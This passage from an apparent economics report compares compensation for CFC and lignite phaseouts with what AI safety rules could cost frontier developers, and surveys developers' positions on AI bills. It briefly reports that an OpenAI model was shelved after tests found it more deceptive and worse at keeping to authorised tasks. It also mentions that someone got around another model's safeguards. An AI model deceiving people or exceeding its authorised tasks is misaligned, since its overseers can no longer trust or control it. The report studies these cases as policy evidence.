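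| Settlement | $82 million |

India was to receive $12 million at once, $22 million over the next two years, and $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009. At a 6% discount rate, these payments were worth about $65 million at the start. India made no more than 22,588 tonnes of CFCs in 1999, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*. At $1.50 a kilogram, a typical price a decade earlier, that output would sell for about $34 million, so the settlement was worth roughly two years of sales. In return, India's producers had to keep output within falling annual limits and stop production in 2010.

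Payments to producers were themselves a concession. According to Sagar, in *Producers To Get Cfc Phaseout Aid For Producers*, only Indian industries that used CFCs received aid at first, and the government later decided to include producers. Four companies then stood to benefit: SRF, Navin Fluorine, Gujarat Fluorochemicals and Chemplast. They generally depended more on CFCs than DuPont did, but not all were single-business firms. Gujarat Fluorochemicals then made little except refrigerants, while SRF mainly made tyre cord and Navin Fluorine belonged to a textile group.

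China closed its CFC and halon capacity nearly three years ahead of schedule, according to the World Bank (2013), and India also finished early, ending almost all CFC production in 2008. The parties had bargained over the price of closing, and once they agreed on it, the producers don't seem to have tried to keep their plants open. India accepted less than half of what the World Bank thought closure would cost, so full compensation was apparently unnecessary.

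However, the money came with a binding treaty that restricted trade with countries outside it. Kelly notes that China also used regulations, pricing policies and penalties to meet its targets. Demand was falling too, partly because multinational companies were changing their own factories. Andersen and colleagues report that multinationals used 80–90% of the ozone-depleting solvents in Thailand to make exports. The producers may have accepted $82 million because they expected their business to disappear anyway.

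### Paying again for the substitutes

Many CFC users switched to HCFCs, which the treaty also restricts. In 2013 the Multilateral Fund agreed to give China up to $385 million to end HCFC production by 2030, more than twice what it had paid for CFCs. The sum also covered retiring capacity that China wasn't using, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. China made 92% of the developing world's HCFCs, which gave it a strong position in the talks. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China Agrees to Massive Climate Mitigation* describes those talks as "extended and controversial".

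The terms were meant to prevent a company from taking the money and continuing to make HCFCs. China had to dismantle production lines that made HCFCs only for controlled uses, and plants that received funding couldn't switch to making HCFCs as raw material for other chemicals, which the treaty doesn't restrict. The fund would also verify progress before paying more, according to Pick-upau (2013), a Brazilian environmental group. Developing countries have since cut their use of HCFCs faster than the treaty requires. But the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) notes with concern that these countries have produced more HCFCs than they consumed every year since 2014.

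Some companies can be paid a third time. According to UNEP, those that replaced CFCs or HCFCs with HFCs are eligible for help in giving up HFCs. That is reasonable if they adopted HFCs because the treaty's experts recommended them, but it also gives a company choosing a substitute less reason to worry that governments will later restrict it.

For years, a related scheme let factories that make HCFC-22 earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a byproduct that is a greenhouse gas 14,800 times as powerful as carbon dioxide. When the credits ended, the factories might have started releasing the gas, so the Chinese government introduced its own payments, according to the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018). Emissions fell only because the factories continued to be paid, whereas closing a plant permanently removes the need for further payments.

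### Paying German lignite companies

Germany's lignite companies resisted more openly. Lignite is a soft brown coal that is rarely worth transporting because it contains so much water, so power stations burn it next to the mine. If the power station closes, the mine loses its only customer.

In 2015 the German economy ministry proposed a levy on emissions from old power stations. The operators, the miners' union and the lignite-mining states campaigned against it, and the government dropped the levy within months. Instead, it agreed to pay the operators about €1.6 billion to put 2.7 gigawatts of lignite capacity into reserve and then close it.

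In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038 at the latest. It provided €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG, the two main lignite companies, which negotiated their compensation, accepted a timetable for closing their plants and gave up the right to sue over it. Owners of hard-coal power stations had to compete for compensation in auctions. The government also promised the coal regions up to €40 billion, nearly ten times as much as RWE and LEAG got together.

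RWE said that the law would cost it about €3.5 billion, so by its own account it recovered about three-quarters of its loss. The European Commission, however, questioned whether Germany was compensating the companies for profits so far in the future that they might never have earned them.

In October 2022 RWE agreed to stop burning lignite in 2030 without additional compensation. A higher carbon price had made the years after 2030 look much less profitable, and RWE was investing heavily in wind and solar power. The agreement also let it run two units for longer during that winter's energy crisis. LEAG, which depended almost entirely on lignite, kept its 2038 exit date.

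The difference between the two companies would be expected if exposure share matters, but LEAG's mines are also in a poorer part of eastern Germany, where state governments opposed an earlier date too. RWE's change of position is better evidence that the absolute stake matters, since it accepted a stricter rule after its potential loss fell. The compensation may have made that easier, but the carbon price probably had a larger effect.

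### Firms that choose to be exposed

So far this report has considered assets that a firm already has and a rule threatens, but a firm can also choose its assets for political reasons. *Asset freezing, corporate political resources and the Tullock paradox* (Bonardi and Urbiztondo, 2013) uses the term "asset freezing" for a business decision that sacrifices profit to benefit the government in office. A company might invest more than it needs to, invest in a project it would otherwise reject, or keep an unprofitable factory open until after an election, hoping for better treatment in return.

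This could help explain why companies spend so little on politics compared with what they can gain, a puzzle named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Bonardi and Urbiztondo cite estimates that the American sugar industry made $192,000 in campaign contributions in 1985 and kept a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If firms also use jobs to win politicians' support, their contributions are only part of what they give.

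In the model, a firm can offer the politician in office cash or frozen assets. It prefers to freeze assets if:

*value of frozen assets to the politician ÷ value of the same amount in cash > D ÷ z*

*D* is the inflexibility of the assets and *z* is the size of the firm. For a firm with *z* = 4 and fairly flexible assets (*D* = 2), freezing is the better choice if the politician values a dollar of frozen assets at more than 50 cents in cash. If the assets are very inflexible (*D* = 8), the politician would have to value a dollar of frozen assets at more than two dollars in cash.

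So the best assets to freeze are flexible ones that voters care about, such as jobs in a region with high unemployment. A company can hire people before an election and dismiss them afterwards, but it can't easily undo building a factory. Bonardi and Urbiztondo treat an inflexible investment as a long-term political commitment, which may give a firm bargaining power at first but damage its finances later. The theory therefore applies better to a coal company that keeps 500 unneeded miners on its payroll, which makes the mine look like a declining business with many jobs to protect. It doesn't imply that firms routinely build specific assets to gain political influence.

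Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud argued that losers lobby harder. Bonardi and Urbiztondo reply that "becoming a loser might be endogenous", meaning a firm may accept poor results as part of its political strategy. They offer a model but no data, and suggest testing it by checking whether large firms with low labour costs create more jobs before elections than small firms with high ones.

### Can a government keep its promise to regulate?

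A firm's choice of assets also depends on whether it believes the government will keep to its announced policy. Suppose a government announces a moderate carbon tax, and a company builds a power station that would be profitable under it. Once the company has sunk its money, the government might lower the tax because the company lobbies, or raise it because the station will keep running and paying the tax as long as it covers its operating costs. Economists call a policy time-inconsistent if a government would want to abandon it once people had acted on it.

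Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020), in *All or nothing*, model this problem for the energy sector. Investors in the model foresee that the government will depart from the tax it announced, so the announcement doesn't influence them. The only two policies possible are no carbon tax and a tax so high that nobody invests in fossil energy. The possibility of stranding affects the outcome, but neither policy leaves any stranded assets, because investors correctly predict which one they will get and build accordingly.

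Which policy prevails depends on the lobbying power of those who own land and fossil resources, not on that of fossil and renewable energy companies or on the government's need for revenue. This is probably because an energy company can decline to build a power station and invest elsewhere, but the owner of a coal seam can't turn it into anything else. If so, the most stubborn resistance comes from owners of natural assets, which exist regardless of any advance warning about policy.

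The result is too extreme to describe the world accurately, because real investors predict policy badly and governments do adopt moderate carbon taxes. But it implies that exposure depends partly on the politics investors expect. *The Risk of Policy Tipping and Stranded Carbon Assets* (2019), also a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion about exploration. In its model, when a government abandons its plans for climate policy, companies immediately invest more in exploration and find more oil and gas.

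### Did the lobbying come before the drilling?

*Lobbying and Green Transition in Fossil Fuel Sector* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this from listed American oil and gas companies between 2000 and 2019. Compared with companies that didn't lobby, those that did increased their capital spending by 5.8% in the following year, and their reserves grew by 24.7%. They didn't put significant resources into green innovation or reducing pollution. Lobbying was also followed by better financial performance and higher emissions.

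The order of events doesn't prove that lobbying caused the growth. A company that plans to drill next year has a reason to lobby for permits this year, and it might have drilled even if it hadn't lobbied. The study tries to address this with an instrumental variable, which affects whether a company lobbies but affects its investment only through lobbying. Such variables are hard to find, and the result is only as reliable as the assumption that this one qualifies. Reserves can also grow because a company buys a competitor or because a higher oil price makes more of its oil profitable to extract, which may be why reserves grew so much faster than spending.

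Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that exposure comes before lobbying. One of two identical oil companies might appoint a former senator to run it, start lobbying, win easier access to public land and double its reserves. A researcher who compared the two a few years later would find that the company with larger reserves lobbied more, and might conclude that exposure had caused the lobbying. If causation runs in both directions, studies that compare firms at one moment will usually overstate how much exposure affects lobbying.

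One way to avoid this problem is to study assets that existed before anyone thought of the rule. DuPont built up its CFC business long before scientists linked CFCs to ozone loss, so it can't have done so to resist ozone policy. The same is true of a coal-fired power station from the 1960s. In these cases exposure came first, although later decisions to keep the assets running may still have been political.

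### Before or after companies build

This is an argument for regulating early. The oil field described earlier was worth $2 billion before its owner developed it and $10 billion afterwards, so the owner would have a fifth as much to lose from a ban imposed before development. Angelika von Dulong and four colleagues surveyed the economics of stranded assets. According to the Berlin School of Economics, they expect owners of threatened assets to obstruct strict climate policy. They recommend concentrating on new investment, for example by banning new fossil-fuel plants, which gives existing owners less reason to resist. The same reasoning would apply to any industry in a building boom, such as AI data centres.

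Regulating early also has drawbacks. Governments know less at that stage about the harm and about which restrictions would work. Acting early doesn't remove all opposition either, because owners of coal and oil reserves have something to lose even before anyone builds a mine or well. Announcing a rule without enforcing it can make matters worse if companies rush to build before enforcement begins.

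Compensation can have the same effect. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion and would earn $1.5 billion without a ban, but has a 50% chance of being banned before it earns anything. Its expected earnings are $750 million, so nobody should build it. If investors expect the government to pay $600 million in the event of a ban, the plant's expected value rises to $1.05 billion and it becomes worth building. The government would then have encouraged investors to build a plant whose owners would oppose the ban and have to be paid if it came.

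One solution is to announce a date after which new assets don't qualify for compensation. The Multilateral Fund doesn't pay to convert factories that installed CFC equipment after July 1995 or HCFC equipment after September 2007, so companies that built later did so at their own risk.

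## What could safety rules cost frontier AI developers?

A safety rule could cost a frontier AI developer anything from a few dozen salaries to nearly the company's entire value. Most rules now in force or under discussion are near the low end of that range. The expensive ones would stop a developer from training better models or from selling its existing ones.

Anthropic is the easiest developer to assess because it has just gone public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gave outsiders their first detailed look at its finances. OpenAI is still private, with a latest valuation target of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). SpaceX, which also develops AI, went public in June, but much of its business is rockets and satellites.

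Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $67 billion a year at that rate. At a 10% discount rate, a company must earn $150 billion a year forever to be worth $1.5 trillion. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue, so most of its value depends on growth that hasn't happened yet.

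### What do the developers own?

| Asset | If a rule halts training | If a rule also bans deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Keep earning money | Worth almost nothing |
| Chips and data centres | Can serve existing models | Can do other computing, probably at a much lower price |
| Long-term compute contracts | Still payable, and useful if sales grow | Still payable, with little to use them for |
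| Staff | Can work on products or change employers | Mostly leave |
| Customers | Can keep buying | Leave |
| Expected growth | Mostly lost if the halt is permanent | Lost |

Model weights are highly specific, since they are useful only for running that model or building another one from it. But they go out of date quickly, so a developer that loses a year-old model loses much less than a company that loses a year-old power station.

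Chips are easier to redeploy. Chips used to train a model can usually also run one for customers or do other heavy computing, such as weather forecasting. As with drilling rigs, their resale value depends on how many other owners the rule affects. If one developer stops training, its competitors will want its chips, but they will have chips to spare if they must stop too.

Anthropic owns few chips. In the first half of 2026, it had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). It mostly rents computing power from companies like Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, under contracts worth $630 billion. About 70% of that, or $441 billion, cannot be cancelled. The total depends on what is counted. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud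 services and as much as $750 billion when leased chips are included.

The chips can be redeployed, but Anthropic would still owe what it has promised to pay for them. If it no longer needed the capacity, it would have to find another use for it or pay for it to sit idle. An exception is its contract with SpaceX, which costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic could therefore get out for about $3.75 billion, and SpaceX would then have to find another tenant.

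Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments than Anthropic has. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which is less than one quarter's sales and about one-fortieth of Anthropic's non-cancellable compute commitments.

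Customers can also switch quickly. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the US Department of War announced in June that it had stopped using Anthropic's models for at least two-thirds of its AI work. The department had fallen out with Anthropic over military uses a few months earlier and had political reasons to hurry, so an ordinary business might take longer. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

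Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. AI researchers, like an oil company's drilling engineers, can easily find other work, but this protects their income, not the shareholders' money. Nolan also reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that staff who joined for its safety mission might leave if they thought the company had abandoned its values. A developer that fought every safety rule could lose some staff this way.

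### What would each rule threaten?

The table below compares two frontier AI developers. One has a single business worth $1.5 trillion. The other is a diversified firm, such as Alphabet, worth $4 trillion, including an AI business worth $1.5 trillion. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what Anthropic or Alphabet would lose.

| Rule | Absolute stake | Exposure share, single-business developer | Exposure share, diversified firm |
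|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans | $0.5 billion | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Testing and outside evaluation | $5 billion | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Six-month delay to one model | $6 billion | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Six-month delay to all future profits | $70 billion | 5% | 2% |
| The same delay, plus permanent loss of a tenth of customers | $213 billion | 14% | 5% |
| Permanent halt to training | $1.16 trillion | 78% | 29% |
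| Permanent ban on deployment | $1.5 trillion | 100% | 38% |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic published its plan two weeks before the law took effect. The plan covered risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). If compliance took 50 employees at $1 million a year each, it would cost $50 million a year. At a 10% discount rate, paying that forever is equivalent to paying $500 million now.

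SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). One commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) guessed that these include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and that the stronger Mythos and Fable models may have used more. A developer with one model above the threshold still needs a safety plan, but it doesn't have to publish a report on each model below the threshold.

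SB 53 will cover fewer capable models if developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power. Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations to governments. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer that meets either financial test would be covered if it trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is too few for SB 53 to apply. Anthropic adds that governments may eventually need to define the threshold by what a model can do.

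**Testing and outside evaluation.** Under Anthropic's framework, developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, give an independent evaluator access to their best models, and protect model weights from theft. If these measures cost $500 million a year, the absolute stake would be $5 billion.

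Only spending that the rule causes should count towards the stake. A developer already has good reason to protect its weights, since a thief could use them to sell the same product. A rule that forced developers to screen customers before selling to them could also reduce their revenue. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, or $3.4–4.7 billion a year at its third-quarter rate of sales. Screening could cost a developer some of this revenue, although a developer that enforced its own policies would lose most of it anyway.

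Anthropic's framework suggests that if a developer skips an evaluation, or an evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could fine the developer or stop it from releasing more models until it fixes the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict models already in use.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three proposals in the US Congress that would also let the government block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three is law. The cost of these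 powers to developers would depend mainly on how often the government used them and how long it took to decide.

### What would a six-month delay cost?

Suppose the government takes six months to approve a new model that would add $1 billion a month to a developer's profits. The developer can keep selling its older models and training newer ones while it waits, so it loses about $6 billion. That is 0.4% of the single-business developer's value and 0.2% of the diversified firm's.

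If every later release also came six months late, the developer would at worst receive all its future profits six months later than planned. At a 10% discount rate, $1.5 trillion of value would fall to about $1.43 trillion ($1.5 trillion ÷ 1.1^0.5), a loss of about $70 billion. The loss would be smaller if existing sales continued during the delay, but it might be larger if the developer had to keep paying for compute that it had expected to fund with revenue from the new models.

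Competition could make the delay much more expensive. If competitors face no delay and permanently take a tenth of the developer's customers, the loss rises to $213 billion, with two-thirds coming from lost customers and one-third from waiting. An approval rule that applied to every developer would therefore cost each of them much less than one that applied to a single firm or country. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar warning in Anthropic's prospectus, that strict Western rules could help competitors in less regulated places.

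It is hard to know whether losing a tenth of customers is realistic. Anthropic had trouble keeping up with OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, but its revenue still grew 45% in three months. In a market growing that fast, a developer can fall behind and still sell more than before, but it might lose far more once the market stops growing.

A delay could also make it harder to raise money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so a delay that pushed revenue below target could leave Anthropic with less funding when it needed more. The article also reports that Broadcom's $42 billion of notes for chip rent carry 9% compound interest. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, the debt would grow by about $3.8 billion in the first year.

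The diversified firm could wait more easily because it could pay its bills from other businesses and use spare chips for its own products or its cloud customers. But the table may understate its exposure, because people might use a competitor's chatbot instead of its search engine during the delay. The firm would then also lose revenue from search, which was supposed to help it through the delay.

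### What happened to Fable and Mythos in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

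The government used its power over exports rather than a safety law, but the effect was much the same as a blocked release. It gave no details of the security concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the method had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Roytburg reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model built to write secure code.

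According to media reports that Roytburg cites, researchers at Amazon had found the problem and taken it to the White House. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, but it also sells competing models and could expect to gain some customers if Fable disappeared. It may simply have been worried by what its researchers found.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

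Anthropic has not said how much the 18-day suspension cost. Its total revenue averaged $127 million a day in the second quarter and $183 million in the third. At the midpoint of $155 million a day, sales during the suspension were about $2.8 billion, mostly from models that stayed available. If Fable and Mythos would have increased revenue by a tenth, Anthropic lost about $280 million in sales, or 0.02% of its later value.

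Anthropic's prospectus focuses on less direct costs. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned that the government could do the same again, and that such actions could seriously damage its reputation with customers and investors. Investors don't seem to have been very alarmed. They valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion around the time of the dispute and at $1.5 trillion five months later. The later valuation was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, but AI companies' shares had also fallen generally.

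The dispute suggests that a blocking power can cost developers more when they can't predict how it will be used. A developer that knows which tests it must pass can prepare before a release, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw two models on a Friday evening. Anthropic's own framework includes several limits on government power. For example, an agency could act only on listed violations, and developers could appeal quickly to a court. These limits would reduce developers' expected losses even if the safety standard stayed as strict.

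### How replaceable is one model?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

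In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in place of the model it had shelved. OpenAI had kept selling its older models in the meantime, so its main loss was about a month of extra sales. If it reused much of the shelved model in the new one, it also lost little of the training work.

The computing for a single training run is also fairly cheap. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. Anthropic spent about 70 times that amount, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. Most of what a developer knows about making models therefore comes from other experiments, and the developer keeps that knowledge if a government blocks one model.

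Developers often choose to leave finished models unreleased. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The company had released none of them by early December. A rule that delayed release by a few months might cost little if the developer would have waited that long anyway.

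But OpenAI could replace GPT-6.1 because the problem was with that model. If a government blocked every model above a certain level of capability, training another equally capable model wouldn't help. The developer would have to convince the government that such a model could be safe, and it might not know how.

### What if developers had to stop training?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the precursor provision would cover AI that already exists. A ban on existing systems would take away developers' current sales as well as their growth.

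If a rule only stopped training, developers could use their research chips to serve existing models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research, according to Kahn. Using all of that computing for customers would give it about five times as much capacity to serve them. The research figure may include other spending, since Tully's quarterly figures imply a smaller total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power, which would make it easier to estimate how much they could shift to customers.

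Anthropic would have trouble immediately selling five times as much without cutting its prices. But its first-half revenue was about 14 times that of a year earlier, so demand for existing models might use the extra capacity within a year or two. A short pause is therefore less likely to strand chips than their cost suggests.

A worldwide halt could even make existing weights more valuable, because nobody could make them obsolete. The best developers would keep their lead without spending billions on research to defend it, much as CFC producers with allowances were safe from new competitors. But they would still compete with each other on price, and with free models that are only some months behind. If the halt applied only in the United States, developers abroad would soon catch up.

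Over a longer period, the lost growth would matter much more than the savings on research. If a permanent halt froze a developer's sales at $67 billion a year, and half of that were profit, those profits would be worth about $336 billion at a 10% discount rate. A developer worth $1.5 trillion before the halt would therefore lose $1.16 trillion, or 78% of its value. A one-year pause that delayed all future profits by a year would cost it about $136 billion, or 9%, so the length of a pause matters at least as much as whether there is one.

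Long-term contracts could make the permanent loss even larger. If Anthropic had to pay its $441 billion over ten years, it would owe $44 billion a year. That is more than the $34 billion profit in this example, and far more than the roughly $10 billion a year it would need to spend on computing for customers at its current rate of sales. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, and has since raised another $119.5 billion, before expenses, by selling shares. But that money would eventually run out. If Anthropic failed, the cloud companies would bear part of the loss, as lenders do when oil companies fail.

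The cost would again depend partly on the threshold. A ban on training with more than 10^26 operations would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026, and it would give developers a strong reason to look for better ways of training below the limit. A cap on capability would be harder to get around and would put more of a developer's future sales at risk.

A permanent ban on deployment would leave a single-business developer with almost nothing to sell. Its weights would be nearly worthless, its customers would leave, and chips would fetch low prices because so many would be on the market at once. The diversified firm would lose its entire AI business but still be worth about $2.5 trillion, if its other products didn't depend on the banned models.

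### Are safety rules more like a CFC ban or climate policy?

Publication and testing rules resemble the CFC case because they threaten well under 1% of a developer's value. As in Kennard's model, a larger developer could also profit if the rules drove out some competitors. A fixed cost of $500 million a year is 0.7% of Anthropic's current annual sales, but half the annual sales of a competitor that sells $1 billion a year. A developer that can quickly replace a blocked model with a safer one is in much the same position as DuPont with its substitutes.

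For a single-business developer, a permanent halt to training would resemble climate policy, with an exposure share of 78%, close to the 84% estimated earlier for ExxonMobil under an immediate ban. For a diversified firm with the same AI business, the share would be 29%, still about 15 times the share of DuPont's revenue that came from CFCs. Even Alphabet would therefore probably resist such a rule more than its size might suggest. Approval rules could fall anywhere between the two cases, depending on how long approval took and whether competitors also had to wait.

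Neither comparison accounts for the harm an accident could do to the AI industry itself. CFCs and carbon dioxide damaged the atmosphere over decades, while companies could keep selling CFCs and fossil fuels. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that it says the insurance industry as a whole may not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An accident at one developer could also lead governments to ban every developer's products.

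A rule that prevented such an accident would protect developers' shareholders as well as everyone else. If testing reduced the chance of losing a $1.5 trillion company by one percentage point, it would be worth $15 billion to the owners, three times its assumed cost of $5 billion. The absolute stake would then be minus $10 billion. Nobody knows how much testing reduces the risk, and executives who think an accident is very unlikely would ignore this gain.

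Developers' models and chips also have shorter lives than power stations. A government that waits for a new coal-fired power station to reach the end of its life accepts decades of emissions, but developers replace their models within months and their chips within several years. Transformer reports that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. By then, developers would probably have replaced all the models they sell today, though many of their compute contracts would still have years to run.

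The early-regulation argument from the previous section therefore applies mostly to those contracts. Expected growth already gives investors something to lose, just as an undeveloped oil field does. But a developer that has promised to pay $441 billion for computing power can't scale back its plans in response to a new rule, as one with only hopes of growth could. Tully reports that Anthropic has also begun to buy chips itself and to pay for equipping data centres that other companies operate. The more it builds and commits to buy, the more it would lose if it later had to halt training.

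## Do AI developers' political positions match their exposure?

Anthropic and OpenAI have little other business to rely on if their AI business fails, yet in 2026 both publicly supported an Illinois law requiring outside safety audits. Google, Meta and Microsoft have a smaller share of their value at risk, but they have opposed more safety rules than Anthropic and OpenAI have, in their own names or through trade associations. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies with more at risk resisted regulation more. However, all these rules would cost little relative to the developers' value, so the companies' positions are weak evidence of how they would respond to an expensive rule.

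### What positions have the developers taken?

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against catastrophic risks and allowed the state to sue them over severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, but a year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish information. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Its first version also required audits, but negotiators dropped that requirement after months of heavy influence from industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law, SB 315, and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

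Most of the 2024 and 2025 positions in the table come from Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). "Silent" means no public position in the company's own name was found. The last column covers preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
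| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Supported | No formal position | Supported | Opposed without a strong federal law |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought an exemption | Silent | Supported | Supported |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Silent; trade group opposed | Silent; trade group opposed | Silent | Supported |
| Meta | Opposed | Silent until it passed, then mildly positive | Silent; trade groups opposed | Silent | Supported |
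| Microsoft | Opposed | Silent | Silent; trade group opposed | Silent | Supported through lobbyists |
| xAI | Chief executive supported | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Some of these labels oversimplify the companies' positions. Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs" but added that it was not certain. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters about the bill. Meta lobbied against the bill but officially registered only "concerns".

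OpenAI is hard to classify on SB 53. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's AI code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it already had a federal agreement. Under this proposal, California could have passed almost any safety rule without adding to OpenAI's obligations. The Future of Life Institute recorded this as no public stance on SB 53, but it looks more like an attempt to amend the rules.

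Trade associations opposed several of these bills. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called that bill premature, and the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, asked for a veto. TechNet, whose members include Google, objected that SB 53 was too broad and could expose trade secrets. A trade organisation for other AI companies opposed Illinois's SB 315, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. Google, Meta and xAI did not immediately respond to journalists' requests for comment. A company can let its association oppose a rule and avoid blame for doing so, as DuPont could with the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy.

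A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). TechNet called the proposal that preceded it "a constructive starting point". By early December, a revised FRONTIER Act and two stronger proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, were before Congress. We found no clear positions from the six developers on these later proposals.

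### Does exposure predict these positions?

In the earlier example, a rule requiring testing and outside evaluation costs a single-business developer and a diversified firm $5 billion each. If firms respond to the absolute stake, both should oppose the rule about equally. If they respond to the exposure share, the single-business firm should oppose it more. Neither assumption predicts that only the single-business firms would support SB 315.

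A better test compares one company's responses to different rules. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 315. It had complained that SB 1047's third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hold back innovation, but SB 315 also requires audits and incident reports.

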